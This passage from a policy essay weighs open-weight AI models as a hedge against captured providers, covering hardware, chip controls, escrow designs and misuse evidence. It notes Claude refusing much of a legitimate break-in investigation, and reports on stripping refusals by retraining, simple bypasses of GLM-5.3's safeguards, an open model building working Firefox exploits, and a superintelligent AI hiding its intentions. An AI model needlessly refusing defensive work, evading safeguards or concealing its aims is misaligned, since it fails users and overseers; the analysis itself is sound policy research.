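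| A very small model | 4 billion | 4 | 2 gigabytes | A phone |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs working memory for every open conversation, and long documents or many users increase it. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so a group would probably run the 4-bit K3 on three servers, with about 500 gigabytes of memory to spare. If the 24 accelerators were Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, they could use about 17 kilowatts before cooling, which would be hard to conceal in a flat. Five newer chips with 288 gigabytes each could hold the 4-bit weights.

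Rounding a model's weights to make the file smaller can also bring back censorship, as it did in one of Perplexity's retrained models. Anyone who rounds K3's weights to 4 bits should therefore test that version again.

In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. The student with a question about Taiwan can therefore get a useful answer from a model on a home computer.

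Phones are more limited. The investor Tunguz writes that a Gemma 4 model small enough to run on a phone matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024. His comparison relies on a test of short programming exercises, which are very different from planning a protest over many steps. Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models can't run the agents that activists need.

Lack of skill is another obstacle. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than poor models. A group that waits until its provider has been captured before trying to set up a server may lose weeks.

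### Chips, hosts and download sites

A state or company that wants to control a model but can't find every copy can still restrict access to computing hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. The rule doesn't mention open weights, but it could reduce their supply more than a ban on downloads would.

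Groups that can't afford accelerators have to rent them or use a copy of the model that someone else hosts. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many hosts. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter the same month. A state could pressure OpenRouter as well as the hosts.

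Most people get weights from Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promises to keep the site open to every developer and not to require Nvidia chips. The sale has not closed, and on 4 December Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

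The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Reuters, quoted in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department is concerned about competition. The purchase is also a problem for open weights as a hedge, because one company would supply many of the chips and own the main download site, so a government could pressure a single firm over both.

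Nvidia has a reason to keep its promise because it sells more chips when more people run models. But its support may depend heavily on one person. Gladstein writes in the Journal of Democracy that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned, people in the industry feared the company's backing for open weights would fade.

If the site closed or removed a model, people who already had the files could pass them on by disk or file-sharing. Recipients could check the files against stored fingerprints of the kind Forethought recommends.

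Licences matter mostly to organisations that obey them. Epoch's list of models marks the weights of Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted but those of Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted. Whoever captured a developer could enforce its licence restrictions only against hosts they disliked.

### Developers who stop publishing

The supply of new open-weight models depends on companies that can change their minds about releasing weights. Meta, which made Llama, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a service, according to Epoch's list, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max. But Mozilla noted in September that a major American laboratory had recently returned to open weights.

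Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, but the world's best fallback model was closed for twelve days.

According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), open releases help Chinese developers attract investors and staff, and let customers use models that the developers lack the chips to serve. These incentives could weaken if a developer became famous or got enough chips to sell the service itself.

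### Policy in Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported signs that both governments planned to restrict open weights. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and US officials accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale.

American officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They backed off for now after Silicon Valley objected, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* notes that nearly 200 start-ups opposed broad restrictions because they rely on cheap models. Mozilla's September report says Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

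The government could still restrict who hosts the models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes an order that officials considered in 2025. It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few companies could give such a guarantee, so the order would have removed the hosts that most users need, even though downloads would have stayed legal.

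The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new closed models don't cover open ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests for every model, whatever its origin, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* instead proposes a policy aimed at Chinese models.

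Universal tests would preserve more of the hedge than a ban on Chinese models, because the safest models would stay legal. But they would also let whoever runs the tests block a model for reasons other than safety. The June order against Anthropic's models, which came without detailed reasons, makes this a practical concern. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce it.

China had not settled its policy when Webster wrote in August. Xi Jinping had said in July that countries should encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for secure and controllable AI. Lawfare reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing, and infers that it didn't consider models up to Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

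Webster's explanation is awkward for advocates of the hedge, because he thinks officials have good reason to feel secure and doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor their posts, the models have political restrictions built into their weights, and running the best ones can require millions of dollars in hardware. A dissident who uses a private model to write an excellent appeal still has to publish it somewhere. Webster is inferring the officials' thinking from their behaviour, but China has more experience of controlling information online than any other state, and it has so far allowed these models to be released.

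Webster thinks Beijing might change its mind about open releases if hacking tools threatened China's own interests. If China stopped open releases, the rest of the world would fall back on American models such as Ergo, increasing the lag from three months to six by Raschka's measure. If Washington restricted Chinese models, Americans would face the same longer lag, while people elsewhere would keep the better Chinese models.

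### Publicly funded models

Open-weight models from public institutions depend less on either government and don't depend on any company's sales. Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest example. Its 70-billion-parameter version fits on one accelerator when quantized to 4 bits, so a university or newspaper could run it.

Apertus is well behind the leading models, and a shortage of computing power is only part of the reason. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. The Swiss team trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch estimates 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model from January 2026. Moonshot's advantage must therefore lie largely in design, data and post-training, which a public project could improve without a much larger computer. Matching the best closed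 models would be harder, since Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about ten times higher.

Apertus can already translate documents and answer the student's question. To serve as a fallback for demanding work, a public model would need regular new versions, funding that continues after elections, and staff that companies don't hire away. Several governments could share the cost.

### How a frozen copy ages

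A downloaded model stays the same while its rivals improve. In October K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, three points below the leader, according to Willison. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index between versions, so a revision may account for some of the wider gap. On the common scale that Raschka used, K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its release.

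Mozilla's figures suggest that if open releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the same rate, then after m months the best closed model could handle tasks roughly 2^((4.4 + m)/5.5) times as long as the best open model could.

| Months without a new open model | Lag in months | Length of closed model's tasks, relative to the open model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 10.4 | 3.7 times |
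| 12 | 16.4 | 7.9 times |
| 24 | 28.4 | 36 times |

Less frequent releases would also increase the average lag. If each new open model starts two months behind and nothing better appears for six months, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a year between releases, it peaks at fourteen months and averages eight. Other developers' releases would fill some of the gaps, but a chip shortage in China would delay many of them at once.

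Out-of-date knowledge is easier to fix than weak abilities. The holder can connect an old model to a search engine or give it recent documents. During a capture, though, the captor may also control the search results, so someone would have to collect reliable documents by other means.

A published model becomes easier to run over time because memory gets cheaper. A model that needs three servers in 2026 may eventually fit on one. So far, people with ordinary computers have gained more from new small models that match older large ones, but that progress would end if developers stopped publishing them. Laptop owners would then have to wait for hardware that could run K3, while the captor's model kept improving.

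## Evidence on misuse of open-weight models

A model capable enough to replace a captured service can also help criminals, and publishing its weights makes it available to everyone. In the formula for the hedge's value, C stands for the marginal risk of such a release.

### Marginal risk and permanence

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on how many people try to cause harm as well as on how much the model helps each of them. Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt an attack and two succeed. If a release raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, it adds one successful attack a year. If it also leads another 100 groups to try, six attacks succeed, four more than without the release. Studies of how much a model helps one user don't measure this increase in attempts.

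Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large cumulative increase. If ten successive releases each raise attackers' success rate by a fifth, the rate ends up about six times as high, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

A provider that discovers misuse of a closed model can close accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Open weights work as a hedge because the developer can't take them back, but for the same reason, releasing a safer version doesn't help if attackers keep the old one. The developer also can't monitor what people do with their copies, so oversight depends, as CSET notes, on users being open about what they do,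 which criminals won't be.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could search the web, and one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

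Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain even that. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

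The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Experts had forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the central tasks. Few people did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It also tested models that are now out of date. Even if open-weight models trail closed ones by ten months, the longest estimate so far, the open-weight models of December 2026 are stronger than any model the participants used. Some of the participants' difficulties came from errors that newer models may avoid, such as wrong genetic sequences. Others came from the physical work, where better models might help less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

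Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Trained biologists could judge a model's advice better than novices can, and future users may have better tools. But a real attempt would be harder in other ways, because the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials. The trial shows that models with strong scores on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025, but not whether a current open-weight model would help a trained biologist.

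### Tests with weak or missing safeguards

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate the worst case by training it for dangerous tasks and testing the result. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk threshold in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models.

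This is the right kind of test, because a determined attacker won't use a model as its developer supplied it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and comparing capabilities leaves out how much control OpenAI has over each model's use. It can monitor o3 users and close their accounts, but it can't do that to someone with a copy of gpt-oss.

Government evaluators have mostly tested models with their refusals intact. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack on software with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the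 result shows weak safeguards but not whether the answers would have helped anyone.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result when it tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since many hacking tasks look the same whether an attacker or a defender requests them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI's findings on the earlier model point the same way.

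None of these refusal rates would do much to stop someone who has downloaded the model. CAISI calls its own results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with a copy can remove the refusals altogether. The experiments on Chinese political censorship showed that removing them can cost little.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

Researchers can test hacking more realistically than biology because they can let a model attack real software in a closed environment. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index, lags by six to seven months in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025.

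In a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 lagged behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. The evaluators had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate set of 41 tasks on browser software, it never gained full control of its target, whereas the best models did so in about 20. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so these results apply more to small, neglected networks than to well-run ones.

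The most realistic test used Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. When its maker, Mozilla, fixes a flaw, the fix appears in public code before users get the update, and it can reveal the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

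Preparing the experiment cost much more. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and about as much again on Google's Chrome browser without success. An attacker would also have to lure people to the page. The attacks on the latest versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

There is much less evidence that open-weight models have caused harm than that they could. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions. These discussions show interest in misusing the model but don't show that anyone completed an attack with it.

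So many serious software flaws were disclosed in October that people began calling it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that emergency security teams were under strain and that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. But defenders may have found some of the disclosed flaws first, and closed models find flaws too. Lambert also considers cryptocurrency thefts a poor indicator because they were common long before these models.

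A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April over its hacking ability, had been open-weight from the start. He saw GLM-5.3 as a test of that view because it had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed a month after its release. After Black October he largely stood by his view, though he was "nervous about it" and said "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period of repairs.

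### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The companies behind the July open letter claim that broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. Their best example is Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after Claude refused much of the work. Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence.

Project Glasswing suggests that withholding a model's weights can give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The defenders would have lost this head start if Anthropic had published the weights on the same day.

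AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. But a longer lag also makes open weights a weaker hedge against capture, because the open models citizens could fall back on would be further behind those controlled by the state or company.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can act. A browser maker can write a fix in days and send it to most users within weeks, but a small clinic with old equipment may never install one. Ament and colleagues decline to say which side open-weight models favour overall, but their experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers until users receive it.

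In a statement Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei argues that defence is slower than attack in biology. He fears that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with COVID-19 when the US government's Operation Warp Speed accelerated vaccines. Giving attackers and defenders the same model would not remove this gap, because defenders would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

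This is a good argument against the letter's general claim, but it depends on a capability that nobody has publicly demonstrated. The novices' trial produced no evidence that mid-2025 models had it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that a model's own safeguards are only one obstacle to misuse. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers, and such controls work regardless of which model a person uses.

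The balance between attackers and defenders differs by field. In cybersecurity, defenders who can repair their systems quickly may well gain from open weights, while slower ones lose. In biology, a powerful enough model would favour attackers, and a software update could not correct the mistake of releasing it.

### The case for waiting

Scott Alexander accepts in Astral Codex Ten that open weights will probably cause serious harm, but he argues against restricting them yet. In his view, governments resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly to the first one. He concludes that campaigners should use their influence to push for early action only where waiting for a first disaster would be too late. He considers a takeover by superintelligent AI such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

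He leaves crime out because he expects that if criminals use open weights to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, there will be a panic and a ban long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most attempts fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He also expects AI to double the effectiveness of such attacks before increasing it a thousandfold, so a small AI-assisted attack would serve as a warning.

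Alexander raises the strongest objection himself. Attempts are rare and AI improves fast, so there may be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that interval lasts T years, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−rT)

With one attempt a year and an interval of six months, the chance of a warning is 39%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI tripled the number of attempts, the chance would rise to 78%. These inputs are illustrative, and an attack serves as a warning only if investigators find it and discover that AI helped.

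The permanence of released weights is a bigger problem for his argument. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. Waiting is therefore safe only if none of those models can help cause a catastrophe, even after years of improvements in fine-tuning and tools. This makes his argument stronger for hacking than for biology, because software makers can fix the flaws that an old model can exploit.

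AI Frontiers proposes a related rule, which would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. In August 2025 it judged that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". Fourteen months later, an open-weight model could attack current versions of Firefox, and the evidence for this emerged after Z.ai had published the weights. AI Frontiers would allow mandatory outside evaluations before release if necessary, which would provide some of the evidence before the weights are published.

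Delaying restrictions could also weaken the hedge. If Alexander is right that a serious attack would bring a sudden ban, people would lose legal access to new open models while governments were claiming emergency powers. A government that wanted to control AI for other reasons could use the attack as its justification. Modest restrictions on the most dangerous releases now might preserve more of the hedge than a ban imposed in a panic later.

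### Safer releases and repairable values

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave access only to selected security partners, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that it published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with them. The delay gave defenders a little time, but anyone could then get the same model, and the Firefox experiment shows that many ways to attack remained.

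A more lasting approach is to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that models trained without documents about biological threats still lacked that knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, with no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, and they were small by current standards. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can write and repair software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

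Amodei also mentions research on "modular training" by Anthropic and the American company AE Studio, which he calls promising. Modular training aims to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the model, which the developer can then leave out of the published weights. Approved biologists could still use the full model through a controlled service. The method works only if the knowledge stays in that part, and Amodei's statement gives no results.

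Developers could try to build safeguards that keep a model refusing dangerous requests however someone retrains it. These would conflict with the hedge, because nobody could repair a captured model that had them. If Perplexity had been unable to retrain DeepSeek R1, its version would still recite Beijing's position on Taiwan. A captured developer could use the same technique to protect its political restrictions and describe them as safety measures.

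Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training avoids much of this conflict, because removing the model's political refusals doesn't teach it about weapons. This would be especially useful for small models. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that steering away political refusals in these models also weakened refusals of harmful requests, which would do less damage if the models didn't know the dangerous material.

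| Method | If the holder retrains the copy | Effect on repairing captured values |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The holder can remove most refusals | Political refusals are removable too |
| A safeguard that resists retraining | It would remain, if it worked | Could make the repair impossible |
| Filtering the training data | The knowledge is missing until someone supplies it | Little, if the filter covers only weapons |
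| Leaving out a module | The same, if the knowledge stayed in the module | Little, if the module covers only weapons |

If a captor also filtered the history of Taiwan's elections out of the training data, the weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found would help whoever holds the weights, because the model could still use an account of those elections supplied in a prompt. Reliable accounts are easy to find, so the student could get a good answer this way if she knew that something was missing. Developers could make such gaps easier to notice by publishing the list of filtered subjects, which need not reveal the dangerous documents themselves.

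## Designs for escrow, conditional release and rival providers

Published weights can be misused immediately, but they help as a hedge only after a capture. Escrow could keep the hedge without allowing immediate misuse. A developer would deposit the weights with a third party, which would keep them private and release them only under agreed conditions.

### How software escrow works

Businesses use escrow for software that they couldn't easily replace. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells the service, describes a contract between a developer, a customer and an escrow agent:

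1. The developer deposits the program's source code, with instructions for building it.
2. The developer updates the deposit as the program changes.
3. The agent checks the deposit. In a thorough check, engineers build a working program from it without the developer's help.
4. If the developer goes bankrupt, stops supporting the program or seriously breaches the contract, the agent gives the material to the customer, who may use it internally but not sell it.

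If the developer contests a release, the dispute can go to arbitration. Storing the deposit costs £1,400 to £1,850 a year, and fully checking it can cost more than £15,000. If the developer goes bankrupt, the law may let its creditors seize the deposit, which would defeat the arrangement.

Escode also sells "AI escrow", which covers weights, training settings and the hardware a model needs. It protects a customer whose supplier fails commercially. One release trigger is close to corporate capture, since a customer can claim the deposit if a new owner doesn't maintain equivalent protection. The triggers don't include a government order.

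The best precedent for an escrow that serves the public is a Norwegian foundation that protects Qt, a toolkit for building the windows and menus of computer programs. KDE, a community that makes free desktop software with Qt, set up the foundation with Qt's owner in 1998. If the owner stops developing a free edition, the foundation may release Qt under a permissive licence. The owner and KDE each appoint two voting members to the board, and KDE's members decide ties, so the owner can't block a release. The arrangement has survived the sale of Qt to Nokia and then to Digia, though the parties have had to revise the agreement four times.

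The Qt trigger is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a free edition exists. The foundation also has little to keep secret, since Qt's code is already public and its main job is to protect a legal right to that code. An escrow for unpublished weights would also have to keep the weights themselves secure.

No working escrow of this kind appears to exist for the weights of a frontier model.

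### Adapting escrow to weights

Recipients would need the weights, the code that runs them and the system prompt, which accounted for much of the difference in Grok's case. The deposit should also include the model's specification, which states how the model should behave and would give outsiders a standard for judging later changes. The developer's evaluation records should be included too, to show which dangerous tasks the model can do and how it answered political questions before any capture. The holder should load the deposited weights and compare their answers with those of the live service, in case the developer has deposited a different model.

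The holder could be a company, a university or a foundation. It should be independent of the developer's owner and preferably outside the reach of the developer's government.

Someone also has to decide who gets the copy of the model. Releasing it to everyone would help criminals as much as citizens. A few chosen hosts could keep filters that block help with weapons and hacking, but a state could pressure them. Either way, people need machines ready to run the model. Escode sells something similar for online software, a dormant copy of the service that the customer can switch on at once.

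### A secret order to change the model

Suppose that on 1 March a government secretly orders a provider to make its model play down evidence of fraud in an election due in June, and forbids it from telling anyone. The provider has already deposited its weights with a foundation in the same country, and the foundation must publish them if a state forces the provider to change the model's values.

The release condition is met from the first day, but nobody who knows this is allowed to say so. On 1 April the provider makes its monthly deposit, which now contains the retrained model. If the foundation keeps only the latest version, it has now erased the earlier copy, which people will need. In May, outside researchers notice that the model's answers about the election have changed. The provider calls this a routine update. The arbitrator has no order to examine and no clear test of what counts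 as a change in values. In July, after the election, the government secretly forbids the foundation to release anything.

The release trigger is the hardest part of an escrow scheme to fix, and fixes to other parts have drawbacks. Keeping every version of the model would stop a captured version from replacing the sound one, but the sound one would slowly go out of date. Moving the foundation abroad would protect it from a direct order, but the government could treat depositing the weights there as an illegal export.

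| Trigger | In this scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider asks for release | Fails unless its staff defy the order | An owner who is the captor will never ask |
| A court or regulator certifies a capture | Probably fails | The captor may control the court |
| Outside tests show that answers have changed | Could work in May | Ordinary updates change answers too |
| The provider stops publishing a regular statement that it has received no secret orders | Could work in April | A court may treat the silence as a breach of the order, and a forgotten statement could release the weights |
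| A fixed date passes | Works if the date comes before the election | The weights come out however dangerous they are |

A test sensitive enough to catch small changes, like Kröger and Barkett's, would raise too many false alarms. An auditor can investigate a false alarm, but nobody can take back weights released by mistake. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights would also have a reason to fake evidence of capture. The contract could require both a missing statement and changed answers before release. This would prevent some mistaken releases but miss more real captures.

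### One holder or several

A developer can encrypt the deposit and divide the key among five holders in different countries, so that any three can rebuild the key. The standard method encodes the key as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two holders learn nothing by combining their points, because some parabola passes through both for every possible key.

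Suppose that thieves have a 5% chance of robbing each holder in any year, that each holder has a 70% chance of co-operating when a release is justified, and that these outcomes are independent across holders. The numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get the weights in a year | Chance of release when justified |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 70% |
| Five holders, each with a full copy | 23% | 99.8% |
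| Five holders, any three needed | 0.1% | 84% |
| Five holders, all needed | Almost none | 17% |

Requiring three of five holders improves on a single holder in both respects. But five allies of one powerful state might all give in to the same threat, and a spy agency that can steal from one holder might be able to steal from three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, and suggests keeping them in a few places.

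*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains the closest proposal for sharing weights between countries, and compares its plan to President Eisenhower's idea of an international nuclear bank. Under the plan, developers could securely transfer weights to licensed organisations in each participating country. Nobody would have to certify that a capture had occurred, because the organisations would have the weights from the start. But if each had a complete copy, the risk of theft would be similar to that in the table's second row.

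Several holders could also run a model together without any of them having all of it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Each holder can keep a different part of the model, or they can use cryptography to split every weight into shares that are useful only in combination. The holders could then offer the public a service and block dangerous requests, so they could respond to a capture without permanently releasing the weights. But they would then be a provider themselves, and a majority of them could abuse that position.

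Splitting a model into parts is less secure than it sounds. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much training it would take to restore a model's performance with some of its parts missing, using models that recognised images and played games. The difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position, so splitting a model into five files of equal size might not give five countries equal control.

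A participant might also collect the missing parts over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes regularly changing the parts so that those collected at different times don't fit together, while the whole model works exactly as before. The aim is to let participants charge for access to a model that none of them can take. The design assumes that most participants are honest, and an attacker might still use what it learns by taking part to build an equally good model.

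### When escrow beats publication

The formula for the hedge's value needs two more terms to cover escrow. Let q be the chance that the holder releases the model in time after a capture, and f the chance that the weights get out when there has been no capture, through theft or a false alarm. Then

value = p × q × B × (v × s × a) − (p × q + f) × C

In the earlier example, publishing the weights was worthwhile if the loss that working copies could avert (B) was at least about 48 times the harm from release (C). If f is 0.05, escrow compares as follows.

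| Chance of timely release (q) | Escrow is worthwhile if B exceeds | Publishing now is better than escrow if B exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 10 times C | About 86 times C |
| 0.1 | About 29 times C | About 50 times C |

Escrow is therefore the better choice over a wide range if it is fairly reliable, but only over a narrow range if it is unreliable. In the unreliable case, people who expect a capture to be catastrophic should still prefer publication. The formula also overstates the case for escrow because it uses the same a for both, although people will find a model harder to set up during a crisis if they have never run it before. And since open-weight models trail closed ones by three to ten months, an escrowed model adds only its extra capability over them and any advantage in values.

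### Preserved models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The reasons given include users' attachment to particular models, research, and the possibility that models have welfare of their own, but not protection against capture. Anthropic keeps the weights itself, with no outside holder and no trigger for release, so anyone who took over the company would also get the archive. The minimum commitment also ends if the company fails, which is when a software escrow would normally release its deposit.

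Preservation helps users more if the old model stays in service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Users can compare its answers with a newer model's, which might expose a change in values. But Anthropic can withdraw Opus 3 at any time and has not promised to keep other models available, because the cost rises with each model it serves.

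### Delayed and conditional release

A developer could instead publish each model after a fixed delay, so that nobody has to prove a capture. If the length of the tasks that closed models can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, a model published after a six-month delay would handle tasks about half as long as the newest closed model could, and one published after a year would handle tasks less than a quarter as long.

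A company that voluntarily delays releasing a model's weights can easily extend the delay, as xAI's apparently unkept promise to open Grok 3 suggests. Nobody outside xAI had a right to the weights.

A law could make the delay binding. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) would require leading labs to release small models distilled from their large ones after a set interval. The main aim is to let safety researchers study the small models and apply the findings to the large ones. The small models would be easier to run and less dangerous, but a much weaker fallback. The proposal suggests enforcing the requirement partly through American export-control law. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, so a government that wanted to control AI would already have the means of enforcement.

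Other plans make release depend on safety instead of a date. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a 2024 US government report, lists mandatory staged release as one option, with access widening as the developer evaluates the model's effects. The American company Thinking Machines, which has published two open-weight models, describes possible stages in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer might offer a monitored service to a few users, then open it to the public, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, and finally publish the weights.

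Fine-tuning on the company's machines would let users repair a model's values before they have a copy of the weights, although the company could still watch them and cut them off. Thinking Machines stresses that the stages don't automatically end in publication, and it has not yet published the conditions that would stop them. That flexibility is sensible for controlling misuse, but it weakens the hedge because a captured developer could keep finding reasons to wait. An outside holder with a deadline could limit the delay, for example by publishing the weights after a year unless independent evaluators find that they would add serious risk.

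### Buying from several providers

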